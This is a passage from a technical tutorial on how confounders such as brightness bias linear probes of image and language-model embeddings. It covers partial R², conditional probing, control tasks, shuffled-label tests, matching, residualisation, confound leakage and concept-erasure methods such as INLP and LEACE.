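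Setting the penalty to zero does not always solve the problem. The zero-penalty result holds when the label is a linear function of the core feature plus unrelated noise, and the regression has the core feature in full. When the probe has only a noisy copy of the target, as in the earlier example, it puts most of its weight on brightness even without a penalty.

### Comparing the embedding with brightness alone

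The simplest way to check for the problem without altering the embedding is to fit y on z alone, using the same data split and metric. This brightness-only baseline scores 0.64 in the running example. The probe on B scores the same, and the probe on A scores 0.36 higher.

A better check is to fit a further probe on the embedding and z together and measure how much it gains over the baseline. The gain is 0.36 for A and 0 for B. Since the baseline leaves only 36% of the variance unexplained, 0.36 is the largest gain possible. Dividing by what the baseline leaves gives the partial R²:

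partial R² = (R² of both − R² of z) / (1 − R² of z).

It is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.26 for the encoder with the noisy copy. Duraphe and colleagues tested for stellar mass beyond luminosity with a similar purpose.

Zhang and colleagues report figures that allow a comparable calculation for redshift, with a much stronger baseline than brightness in one band. Their R² of 0.869 from photometry alone rose to 0.931 when they also gave AION-1 the galaxy's image. The gain was only 0.062, but that is about 47% of the variance that photometry had left unexplained. The 47% isn't exactly a partial R² for a fixed embedding, because adding the image changes the embedding, and the researchers trained a small nonlinear network for each set of inputs.

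Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's, without fitting the two together, works for A and B because both embeddings contain all of z. It can fail when an embedding doesn't. Suppose an encoder stores only y − 0.8z, the part of y that brightness can't predict. A probe on this embedding scores 0.36, which is 0.28 below the baseline, so the encoder appears to add nothing to brightness. But the embedding and z together recover y exactly, and the partial R² is 1.

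Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a general version of the combined fit for this reason. They fit one probe on the baseline joined to the embedding and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, then take the difference in performance. They measure it as the reduction in uncertainty about y that a chosen family of predictors can achieve. For linear probes with normally distributed errors, this comes to

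−½ log₂(1 − partial R²) bits,

which is 0 for B and about 0.22 for the encoder with the noisy copy.

In their experiments, the baseline was a word's identity and the target was its grammatical category. For the language model ELMo, simple subtraction gave an information gain over the baseline of 0.20 bits in one layer and 0.16 in the next, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a larger model, the information about grammatical category that word identity already supplied faded in later layers, but the remaining information persisted much deeper.

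An image encoder could show the same pattern with brightness. If its later layers lost brightness but kept other evidence about redshift, the probe's score would fall. Subtracting the baseline's score would then give a smaller result, even though the baseline already included the lost information.

Partial R² becomes unreliable as the correlation approaches 1. If brightness alone explains 98% of the variance, an error of 0.01 in the combined score changes the partial R² by 0.5. When the correlation is perfect, as in the bottom row of the texture experiment, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

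A positive partial R² also doesn't guarantee that the original probe will work on new data. The embedding with the noisy copy contains information about y beyond brightness, but the probe fitted on it is still almost useless when brightness no longer correlates with y.

### When the baseline is too simple

All these comparisons credit the encoder with any information the baseline misses, including information about brightness itself. For example, a baseline that is linear in magnitude misses any curved relation between magnitude and the target.

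For example, let z be normally distributed and let the target be

y = 0.8z + 0.4(z² − 1)/√2 + noise,

with enough noise to bring the variance of y to 1. A linear baseline explains 64% of the variance. An encoder that stores z and z², and nothing else, explains 80%. Its partial R² is 0.44, although every number in its embedding is a function of brightness. Adding z² to the baseline reduces the partial R² to zero.

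This could easily happen with real data. Flux is a nonlinear function of magnitude, and an encoder may preserve approximations of both. The baseline should therefore use a flexible method, such as decision trees or a small neural network. The investigator can then give the baseline's held-out predictions to the linear probe as an extra input, so that nonlinear effects of brightness alone don't count toward the probe's improvement over the baseline.

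Errors in the brightness measurement have a similar effect. If the catalogue records z with an error variance of 0.1, the baseline's R² falls from 0.64 to 0.58. Encoder B, which encodes z exactly, then has a partial R² of 0.14.

A baseline with only one photometric band leaves out colour. This is fine for testing whether the encoder holds anything beyond overall brightness, since colour then counts as a gain, but testing whether it holds anything beyond photometry requires every band in the baseline. Zhang and colleagues used nine photometric inputs, whereas the original evaluation of AION-1 used four, and they note that this made their baseline stronger.

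Even so, the image might have improved their redshift predictions only by providing a better measurement of each galaxy's flux. They tested a related possibility by replacing each image with a compact blob of light that had the same flux in every band. If the image's only contribution had been its total flux, this would have made no difference, but R² fell from 0.931 to 0.556. Artificial images could confuse the model for other reasons, but R² was 0.671 among the most compact galaxies and 0.309 among the most extended, as one would expect if the model used the spatial distribution of the light.

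### Why shuffled labels and control tasks miss the confound

A common check is to shuffle the labels at random and refit the probe. If the score falls to chance, the original result was not due to overfitting. But ordinary shuffling breaks the link between y and z as well as the link between y and the embedding. With shuffled labels, the probe on B scores about zero, so its original 0.64 looks like a real finding.

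Control tasks have the same limitation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo identified grammatical categories with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. These results are useful evidence of how much a probe can memorise, although *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are rather unlike natural language, since the best possible model for one is a pure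 memoriser.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target. Encoder B is a counterexample. If each kind of object received a random label, a linear probe on B would do little better than chance, because one brightness value can't identify hundreds of kinds. So the probe's selectivity would be close to its full score of 0.64.

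A control task that assigns a random label to each brightness level wouldn't solve this. A linear probe on B would still do badly on it, because the labels jump up and down from one level to the next. The probe can fit the real target because it rises steadily with brightness.

Shuffling the real labels only among cases with similar brightness does help. This preserves the relation between y and z but breaks any further link between y and the embedding. With very narrow brightness bands, the probes on both A and B score 0.64 on the shuffled labels. On the real labels, the probe on B still scores 0.64, while the probe on A scores 1.

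Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, tested this restricted shuffling on simulated patients. In one simulation, the confounder had a correlation of 0.8 with the disease, and the disease also affected the measurements directly. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.98 on the real labels and close to 0.9 on the restricted shuffles, so the confounder explained much, but not all, of the performance. In another simulation, the disease had no direct effect, and the AUROC of about 0.75 on the real labels was well within the range of the shuffled scores. Chaibub Neto also proved that subtracting the average covariance under restricted shuffling from the ordinary covariance gives the partial covariance, which links this test to the partial R².

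Brightness is continuous, so the investigator has to divide it into bands, and if the bands are wide, the shuffled score misses some of the confounding. In the running example, ten bands with equal numbers of cases give a shuffled score of 0.59 on B, close to the correct 0.64. Two bands give only 0.26, which would make B appear to hold a lot of information beyond brightness.

However, the shuffled score doesn't measure only the probe's reliance on brightness. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) points out that restricted shuffling leaves the new labels dependent on the old ones. In a band where most cases are positive, a truly positive case is likely to receive a positive label again. In the running example, an encoder that stored y but not z would therefore still score 0.41 on the shuffled labels. The gap between the real and shuffled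 scores is easier to interpret than the shuffled score alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the method to language models, where the nuisance is a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. The probes predict whether transplanting a state will succeed, and transplants from early positions succeed more often. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The probes must therefore have detected something besides position.

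A shuffled-label control and a pixel baseline can give very different results, as an experiment on video shows. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) probed seven frozen video question-answering models to test whether their embeddings reveal if the evidence needed for an answer has appeared yet. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.733 to 0.905, compared with 0.467 to 0.506 when the labels were shuffled. This control alone can't establish that everything above 0.5 was information about the evidence.

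But a probe that used only luminance, contrast and motion scored between 0.576 and 0.659, depending on how the researchers chose the clips without evidence. Simple pixel properties therefore partly predicted the target, which the test with shuffled labels didn't show. The baseline includes motion, so luminance alone may predict less. Ben-Ami and colleagues scored the pixel baseline and the embeddings separately, so the figures don't show how much the embeddings would add to the baseline in a combined fit.

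They ruled out the pixels more firmly as an explanation for the probe's score by pairing each of two clips from the same video with the same two questions. Each clip contained the evidence for only one of the questions, so every clip appeared once with each label, and any measure based only on the pixels, including brightness, had to score exactly 0.5. The probe scored 0.727. This design needs a target that can change while the image stays the same. A galaxy has only one redshift, so the nearest equivalent is to compare different galaxies that are equally bright.

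## Matching images and regressing brightness out

Comparing only galaxies that are equally bright changes the sample but not the embedding. A second simple approach subtracts the part of the embedding that brightness predicts, and a third changes the brightness of the images before they reach the encoder.

### Matching and reweighting

Matching on brightness for a yes-or-no target means pairing each positive case with a negative one of about the same brightness and dropping cases without a partner. Brightness then has nearly the same distribution in both groups, so it no longer predicts the target. Experimenters can sometimes match brightness in advance. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, give the example of showing people pictures of faces and houses with similar luminance before trying to tell from brain activity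 which they saw.

Brightness alone doesn't help a probe fitted on matched data. With the encoder that outputs z and a noisy copy of y, the probe relied mainly on brightness when ρ was 0.8. If y and z are unrelated in the fitting data, the best probe multiplies the noisy copy by 0.5 and gives z no weight. Its R² is 0.5 whatever the correlation between y and z in new data. But the embedding still contains brightness, so another probe fitted on unmatched data will have the same problem.

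The main cost is data. In the diagnosis example, where half the patients are positive and brightness is normally distributed in each group, matching keeps a share of the cases equal to

2Φ(−ρ / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Reweighting keeps every case but counts some more than others. The weight

w = p(y) p(z) / p(y, z)

is large for combinations of target and brightness that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. A few heavy cases can then dominate the fit. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted cases that would give roughly the same precision.

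| Correlation ρ | Cases kept by matching | Effective sample after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 4% | below 0.001% |

Reweighting does worse at high correlations because it preserves the full range of brightness in both groups, so a few very faint positive cases may have to represent a large part of the positive group. Matching drops that part of the range instead. When the target is numerical, reweighting reaches its limit at a lower correlation. If y and z are jointly normal, the variance of the weights is infinite once ρ reaches 0.5.

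Weighting cannot help with combinations of distance and apparent brightness that never occur. At 1,000 megaparsecs, a galaxy of apparent magnitude 10 would need an absolute magnitude of −30, far beyond any ordinary galaxy. In a sample matched on apparent brightness, near and distant galaxies can therefore be compared only over the range of brightness where both occur. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same problem for grip strength, which differs so much between men and women that matching the sexes on it would discard much of the data from the strongest and weakest people, and so narrow the range on which the model trains.

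Stratifying means dividing the data into brightness bands and fitting or scoring the probe within each. It avoids the search for matching images, but brightness still varies inside a band. With ρ at 0.8 and ten equally large bands, brightness explains less than 1% of the variance in y within the two middle bands, but 23% within the brightest and faintest. Narrower bands at the extremes reduce that share but leave fewer cases in each.

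### When balancing raises the score

Snoek and colleagues found that balancing the data to remove a confounder often raised a probe's score, although removing a confounder should lower the score or at least not improve it much. They tried to predict gender from brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, with brain size as the confounder. Brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6, and alone it predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 measures classification accuracy, and chance here was 0.5).

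The researchers removed people from the sample until the correlation was no longer significant at the 10% level. This excluded 46% of the cases for one kind of scan and 40% for the other. Even so, the classifier often scored higher than it had on the full sample, especially with the first kind of scan. The balance was only approximate, because with the 117 people left in that analysis, a correlation of 0.15 would not have been significant.

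Snoek and colleagues attributed the increase in accuracy to balancing, which tends to remove cases that are hard to classify. In the simulated dataset with the largest effect out of 1,000, accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. The classifier had misclassified 75% of the removed cases and 20% of the retained ones. In their brain data, the people removed were also harder to classify.

The encoder that stores only y − 0.8z shows how this can happen. When y and z are both high, the two terms largely cancel, so the output is a poor predictor of y. Such cases are common when ρ is 0.8, and the probe's R² is 0.36. If y and z become uncorrelated but keep their variances, R² rises to 0.61 with the same encoder.

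Snoek and colleagues call the increase a bias and reject balancing by subsampling. That seems too strong if the question is how a probe would perform where brightness and the target are unrelated. But the balanced score doesn't estimate performance on the original population, and comparing it with the unbalanced score doesn't measure how much the probe relied on brightness.

Another option is to resample cases instead of discarding them. *Uncontrolled eating and sensation-seeking partially explain the prediction of future binge drinking*, a study of adolescent brain scans, sampled people with replacement until the nuisance had the same distribution in every category of the target. It cites earlier work on the same kind of prediction in which this method did better than either discarding cases or regression. However, resampling adds no new people, so a rare combination of nuisance and target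 values is still represented by the same few cases. The investigator also has to split the data before resampling, or the same person may appear in both the training and test sets.

Subsampling can also fail unnoticed. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) use it to build test sets. They warn that if y and z are too strongly related, every attempt may select the same cases, and repeating the evaluation then doesn't show how much the score varies. They suggest drawing several subsets with different random seeds and checking how much these overlap.

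### Regressing brightness out

Residualising keeps all the cases and changes the embedding. For each coordinate, the investigator fits a linear regression on brightness and subtracts the prediction:

x′ = x − Cov(x, z) Var(z)⁻¹ (z − z̄),

where z̄ is the mean brightness. Every coordinate of x′ then has zero covariance with z in the data used for the fit. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an eraser discussed in the next section, proves for categorical nuisances that zero covariance is exactly what prevents linear predictors from reading them.

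The formula works for several nuisance variables at once if z is a vector. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, the researchers regressed out eight properties of the displays, including average luminance, before using magnetic brain signals to decode what people had seen.

On encoder B, which stores only z, residualising leaves nothing. On encoder A it turns (y, z) into (y − 0.8z, 0), and a probe for y then scores 0.36. No linear probe can do better on fully residualised features, because brightness predicts 64% of the variance in y, and that part of y has zero covariance with every remaining feature. A low score after residualising can therefore mean that the encoder stores little information about y or that ρ is high.

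To separate the two, the investigator can residualise y as well. The probe's score then equals the partial R² from the combined fit, but residualising y doesn't restore the information that y and z share.

The method needs a value of z for every image, including new ones. This is easy with a complete photometric catalogue, but a hospital may not have kept the original pixel values or exposure settings. If z is measured with error, some brightness also remains in B after the subtraction. In the running example, with an error variance of 0.1, a probe on B still explains about 6% of the variance in y.

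A linear regression also misses curved relations. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is z², where z is normally distributed with mean zero. The covariance between z² and z is zero, so residualising leaves that coordinate unchanged. In the earlier example where y depends partly on z², a linear probe could still explain 16% of the variance in y from brightness alone.

Chyzhyk and colleagues describe an extension that predicts each feature from z with a polynomial or a more flexible model, such as a random forest, and subtracts that prediction. However, an overly flexible model also fits chance patterns, so it may remove information about the target that is unrelated to the nuisance.

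### Fit the regression inside the training folds

Snoek and colleagues found that residualising the whole dataset once and then cross-validating the probe could push the score below chance, even though the regression never uses y. In their brain data, this happened in every analysis of one kind of scan and some analyses of the other.

The extreme case, in which the nuisance is identical to the target, shows why. After regression on the whole dataset, each feature has zero covariance with y. Divide the cases into a training part of size n₁ and a test part of size n₂, and measure the covariances c₁ and c₂ around the overall means. Then

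n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ = 0.

If a feature has a positive covariance with y by chance in the training part, the probe learns that pattern, but the covariance must be negative in the test part. With ten folds, the training part is nine times the size of the test part, so the negative covariance is nine times as large in magnitude.

The effect is weaker when z and y are less correlated. Snoek and colleagues simulated features that contained no information about the target. As the correlation with the nuisance rose and they added more features, accuracy fell further below 50%. With a perfect correlation and 1,000 features, it reached zero.

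The remedy is to estimate the regression coefficients and means from the training part alone, then use them for both parts. The subtraction still uses each test image's own z, but that z doesn't affect the coefficients. In the simulations, this brought accuracy back to 50%. On the brain scans, the classifier did worse than with no correction but remained well above chance, which suggests that brain size didn't account for all of its success.

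The published 2019 version concludes that, among the methods tested, only this form of regression "appears to appropriately control for confounds". The conclusion applies to linear effects and the linear classifier that Snoek and colleagues used. With a nonlinear predictor, the same correction can increase the confound's influence.

### How subtraction can add brightness

Because the formula subtracts a multiple of z, it can add brightness information to features that had none. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is exactly zero for 90% of images, and by chance it covaries slightly with brightness in the fitting data, giving a slope of 0.01. After residualising, those zeros become −0.01(z − z̄), so the coordinate now encodes the exact brightness of those images.

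A linear probe can't use this because the other 10% of images cancel the covariance, but a decision tree can separate the values close to zero from the rest and then split them by size. If brightness correlates with y, this improves the tree's predictions.

*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the effect with an extreme test that treated the target itself as the nuisance and regressed it out of the features. A small decision tree using the original features had an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting whether bank customers would take out a term deposit. After the regression, which should have removed everything useful, the AUROC was 0.98. The features had barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions.

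Hamdan and colleagues tested whether the regression had uncovered a real pattern that the nuisance had hidden. They shuffled each feature among the customers before regressing out the target, so that the features held no information about any customer. The AUROC was still 0.99, compared with 0.48 without the regression. Fitting the regression only on training data did not prevent this, because the subtraction used each test customer's own target value.

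They repeated the test on ten standard datasets. Scores rose on eight datasets with decision trees, on seven with random forests, and on seven with small neural networks. Logistic and linear regression scored lower, as they should. Nuisance variables with correlations between 0.2 and 0.8 with the target also raised random forests' scores on some of the datasets, and stronger correlations tended to have larger effects.

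Rounding and skewed distributions increase the risk. In the 2022 preprint of the study, Hamdan and colleagues generated a random feature and a random target, and again regressed the target out of the feature. The model could not predict the target from the full-precision feature (R² = −0.08), but when they rounded the feature to one decimal place, R² rose to 0.70. Stored embeddings usually have much finer precision, so rounding is probably less of a problem for them, but many networks produce skewed coordinates or exact zeros.

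In the preprint's most worrying example, Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 speech features from 126 people to identify those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest had an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised it to 0.86, and regressing out the depression score alone raised it to 0.91. With shuffled speech features, regressing out the depression score alone still gave 0.84. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the depression score, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61.

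Because of this result, a later study of the same subject, *Exploring voice as a digital phenotype in adults with ADHD*, repeated its analyses without the correction, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.05. The main analyses corrected for sex, age and education, but not for depression, which was unrelated to ADHD symptom severity in that sample. So regression followed by a random forest doesn't always leak badly, but investigators have to check for it.

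The easiest check is to run the analysis with and without the correction. If the score rises after correction, the increase needs an explanation. Shuffling the features before the correction tests for leakage more directly, though it can miss leakage that depends on how the feature and the nuisance vary together. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, a feature and a target were related only through a nuisance with two values. Regressing out the nuisance moved one group's feature values into a gap between the other group's, and a decision tree's R² rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Ordinary shuffling did not reveal the leakage, but shuffling within each group reproduced the increase.

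Most of this matters little for a linear probe, but it does matter when someone passes residualised embeddings to a nonlinear predictor, such as the small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on AION-1. The combined fit on the embedding and brightness avoids the problem because it leaves the features unchanged.

### Changing brightness before encoding

Instead of correcting the embedding, an investigator can equalise the images. A common method subtracts an image's mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation:

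p′ = (p − mean) / standard deviation.

Multiplying every pixel by the same positive number, or adding a constant, leaves p′ unchanged, so overall luminance and contrast aren't directly available to the encoder. In galaxy images, dividing all the bands by the same number preserves colour, while rescaling each band separately removes it.

But brightness affects more than the size of the pixel values. Suppose two galaxies look alike except that one has a hundredth of the other's flux. If most of the noise comes from the night sky, both images are equally noisy. Scaling the galaxies to the same flux makes the noise around the faint one 100 times as strong as around the other. An encoder could then infer faintness from the noise. Histogram equalisation and contrast adjustments have the same weakness.

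An investigator can also rescale each image to the brightness of one chosen at random from the dataset. This makes the new brightness unrelated to the target without discarding any images. Noise is again a problem, because dimming a bright galaxy also dims its noise, and the result doesn't look like a real faint galaxy unless the investigator adds noise. Brightening a faint galaxy is harder, since it can't recover detail the telescope never recorded.

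Edited copies can also be used to measure how sensitive an embedding is to brightness. If f(p) is the embedding of image p, then f(ap) − f(p) is the change caused by multiplying its pixels by a, with the subject held fixed. But a frozen encoder may react partly because the edited image looks unnatural, so this change may not match the difference between real bright and faint objects.

### The same galaxy from two telescopes

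Pairs of real images of the same object make artificial edits unnecessary. *Learning What's Real* (Mercader-Perez, Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 galaxies that both the Legacy and Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) surveys had photographed to try to separate the galaxies' own properties from the effects of the telescope and observing conditions.

The method trains two encoders together with an image generator. To reconstruct one survey's picture of a galaxy, the generator uses the outputs of both encoders. The "physics" encoder receives the other survey's picture of the same galaxy. The "instrument" encoder receives pictures of up to five different galaxies that the first survey photographed nearby in the sky, under similar conditions. Neither encoder receives the picture being reconstructed, so the physics encoder does best by representing what the two pictures of the galaxy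 share, and the instrument encoder by representing what neighbouring pictures from one survey share.

Before training, the researchers put both surveys on the same flux scale. A survey's zero point, ZP, is the magnitude that corresponds to one unit of its recorded flux, and the scales differ by a factor of

10^((ZP − 22.5) / 2.5)

when the reference zero point is 22.5. For a zero point of 27 the factor is 63. This corrects a difference between surveys without making faint galaxies as bright as others. They also compressed the range of pixel values with an arcsinh function.

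They then trained small neural networks to predict properties of the galaxies and of the observations. The table gives R² on held-out galaxies. Depth here is the faintest magnitude at which the Legacy survey could detect a typical galaxy at a given position in the sky.

| Property | Physics encoder | Instrument encoder | AION-1 | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 0.801 | 0.535 | 0.857 | 0.514 |
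| Stellar mass | 0.755 | 0.491 | 0.818 | 0.485 |
| Legacy depth | 0.185 | 0.682 | 0.426 | 0.202 |
| Number of Legacy exposures | 0.074 | 0.501 | 0.166 | 0.073 |

The physics encoder kept most of the information about redshift but no more about depth than an untrained network did. AION-1 predicted redshift slightly better but also retained more about the observing conditions. The separation is incomplete, since the instrument encoder's output still predicted redshift about as well as an untrained encoder's did. The redshift comparison used fewer than 500 test galaxies, so small differences between encoders may be due to chance.

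When Mercader-Perez and colleagues gave the instrument encoder randomly chosen galaxies from the same survey instead of neighbouring ones, its R² for depth fell from 0.68 to 0.20.

How well this training handles brightness depends on where the correlation comes from. Calibration and observing conditions can differ between two pictures of the same galaxy, so the training can separate their effects from the galaxy's own properties. The faintness caused by distance is the same in both pictures, so the physics encoder is likely to keep it, and a redshift probe on the encoder's output could still rely on it.

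The method also requires overlapping observations, which limits the training data to the parts of the sky that both surveys cover. The medical equivalent would be X-rays of the same patients on two machines, taken close enough together that the patients' condition had not changed. Hospitals have little clinical reason to collect such pairs, and each extra X-ray exposes the patient to radiation.

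## Linear concept erasure and what it guarantees

Residualising subtracts a multiple of each image's measured brightness, so it can't correct an image whose brightness nobody has measured. A linear eraser avoids this by using a fixed map,

r(x) = Px + b,

where P is a square matrix and b is a list of constants. The investigator chooses P and b using images of known brightness, then applies the same map to any embedding. At that stage the map has only the embedding to work from, so it has to remove whatever a linear probe could use to read brightness.

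Researchers developed these maps mainly to remove gender and similar attributes from text embeddings. Early methods either didn't guarantee complete removal or changed the embeddings more than necessary.

### Earlier erasers

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It starts by fitting a linear classifier for the unwanted property. If the classifier's weights are w, the next step removes the component of every embedding along w:

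x′ = x − w (w·x) / (w·w).

That classifier is now useless, but a new one may be able to predict the property using another direction. The researchers therefore repeat the fitting and projection until no classifier beats guessing the most common category. On vectors for English words, 35 rounds reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated and female-associated words apart from 100% to 49.3%.

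INLP can remove too much. For example, encoder A's embedding is (y, z), where y and z have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear predictor of brightness has weights (0, 1), so the first round leaves (y, 0). A new predictor can still explain 64% of the variance in brightness from y, so the second round removes y as well and leaves nothing. A single projection in a better direction would have preserved y − 0.8z.

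Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proved the general result for linear regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), showing that the direction to project out is the covariance between the embedding and the nuisance. INLP projects out the regression weights instead, which usually point in a different direction, so it may need many rounds.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" introduces RLACE, a method that searches for the projection that makes even the best linear predictor of the concept perform as badly as possible. For regression, this projection has an exact formula. No such formula is available for classification, so RLACE replaces the set of projections with a larger set that is easier to search, and alternates between improving the predictor and improving the eraser.

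They compared the two methods on short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

RLACE therefore removed gender while harming performance on the other task much less. But its classification version uses a numerical search, which doesn't guarantee an exact result.

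Mean projection is simpler. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) subtracted the average embedding of one category from that of the other and projected out the difference. This takes one projection for two categories, or n − 1 for n categories. On word vectors in three categories (male, female and neutral), it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.1%, which is close to chance and about the same as the 34.9% obtained with INLP.

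INLP, which removed many directions, also had a side effect in this comparison. Similarities between word vectors correlated with human judgements at 0.489 after INLP and at 0.373 after mean projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to mean projection, so it didn't depend on removing more gender information. A researcher who erases brightness with many rounds of INLP could likewise mistake the effect of losing dimensions for the effect of losing brightness.

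Mean projection has two limitations here. It requires categories, whereas brightness is continuous, and it doesn't make the smallest possible change to the embeddings.

### When a linear predictor can't beat a constant

Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor reads the nuisance from the embedding better than a constant guess. For brightness and squared error, this holds exactly when

Cov(r(x), z) = 0,

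that is, when every coordinate of the erased embedding has zero covariance with brightness.

To prove this, write x′ for r(x), Σ′ for the covariance matrix of x′, and c for Cov(x′, z). A linear predictor of brightness has the form w·x′ + a. For any weights w, the best choice of a makes the average error zero, and the mean squared error is then

Var(z − w·x′) = Var(z) − 2w·c + wᵀΣ′w.

The best constant guess is the mean brightness, which has an error of Var(z). There are two cases:

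- If c = 0, the middle term disappears. The last term is the variance of w·x′, which can't be negative, so no choice of w brings the error below Var(z).
- If c ≠ 0, set w = tc, where t is a small positive number. The error becomes Var(z) − 2t‖c‖² + t²cᵀΣ′c. For small enough t, the second term outweighs the third, so this predictor beats the constant.

The result also covers ridge regression. Its penalty increases the loss only for nonzero weights, so a ridge probe fitted to guarded data has weights of zero.

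For categories, such as two models of X-ray machine, *LEACE* proves a stronger result that applies to every convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the logistic loss used to fit classifiers are both convex.

The proof codes each category j as a variable Zⱼ that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Then

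Cov(x′, Zⱼ) = P(Zⱼ = 1) × (mean of x′ in category j − overall mean of x′).

Zero covariance means that every category has the same mean embedding. Because the loss is convex, the average loss in a category is at least the loss at the category's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction in a category equals its prediction at the category's mean embedding, which is the same for all categories. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant prediction.

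The converse follows from the logistic loss. For two categories, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the best constant prediction is −Cov(x′, Z). If this isn't zero, some small change in the weights lowers the loss.

The result for all convex losses doesn't extend to continuous brightness. Suppose brightness z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the embedding is the single number z³ − 3z. Its covariance with z is zero, so no linear predictor can reduce the squared error below that of the best constant. But multiplying the embedding by −1/3 gives the prediction z − z³/3, whose average absolute error is 0.53, compared with 0.80 for the best constant. The guarantee for brightness therefore covers linear probes fit with squared error and scored with R², but not every linear probe.

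Even for categories, the theorem doesn't cover accuracy or AUROC, because neither is a convex loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that a linear score can still rank the categories better than chance when their means are equal. Suppose every image from one machine has the embedding 0, while 90% of those from a second machine have −1 and 10% have 9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression gives the embedding zero weight. Yet a cutoff at −0.5 identifies 90% of the second machine's images with no false alarms.

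This also explains a weakness that Haghighatkhah and colleagues found in mean projection. A few outliers can pull a category's mean away from most of its members, which leaves the categories easy to separate after the projection. This can happen even when the theorem's condition holds exactly, because the study measured success by the number of misclassified cases. The guarantee also doesn't extend to nonlinear predictors.

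### Deriving LEACE

The theorem gives a simple condition on the matrix P. Let σ be the list of covariances between each coordinate of x and brightness. (It isn't a standard deviation here.) Since

Cov(Px + b, z) = Pσ,

the map guards brightness exactly when Pσ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including one that sets every embedding to zero. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, chooses the map with the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings. It has three steps.

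**Whiten.** Let μ be the mean embedding and Σ its covariance matrix, and assume for now that Σ has an inverse. Multiply the centred embedding by W = Σ^(−1/2):

u = W(x − μ).

The coordinates of u all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Their covariances with brightness form the list v = Wσ.

**Project.** Remove the component of u along v:

u′ = u − v (v·u) / (v·v).

**Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁻¹ to undo the first step, and add the mean back:

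r(x) = μ + W⁻¹u′.

We can see why this makes the smallest change by rotating the whitened coordinates so that the first one, u₁, points along v. Only u₁ then has any covariance with brightness. Each original coordinate is its mean plus a weighted sum of the u's, and a guarded replacement can't include u₁. Because the u's are uncorrelated, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The best replacement therefore drops u₁ and keeps the other weights unchanged. This argument applies to each coordinate separately, so the same map is best even if some coordinates matter more than others.

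Substituting the definitions of u and v gives the formula for one brightness value:

r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

The vectors x, μ and σ are columns of d numbers, where d is the length of the embedding. The matrix Σ and its inverse Σ⁻¹ are d by d. The superscript T turns a column into a row. The denominator, σᵀΣ⁻¹σ, is a single number.

In the formula, σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the best linear probe's prediction of how much the image's brightness differs from the mean, and the denominator is the variance of that prediction. LEACE therefore residualises the embedding on the probe's estimate of brightness instead of the measured value.

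For encoder A,

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and σ = (0.8, 1),

with the semicolon separating the rows of the matrix. Multiplying gives Σ⁻¹σ = (0, 1), so the probe reads brightness directly from the second coordinate, and the denominator is 1. The result is

r(x) = (y, z) − (0.8, 1)z = (y − 0.8z, 0).

The covariance of the first coordinate with z is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so a linear probe can no longer read brightness.

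| Eraser on encoder A | Output | Mean squared change | R² for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (y, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 0 |
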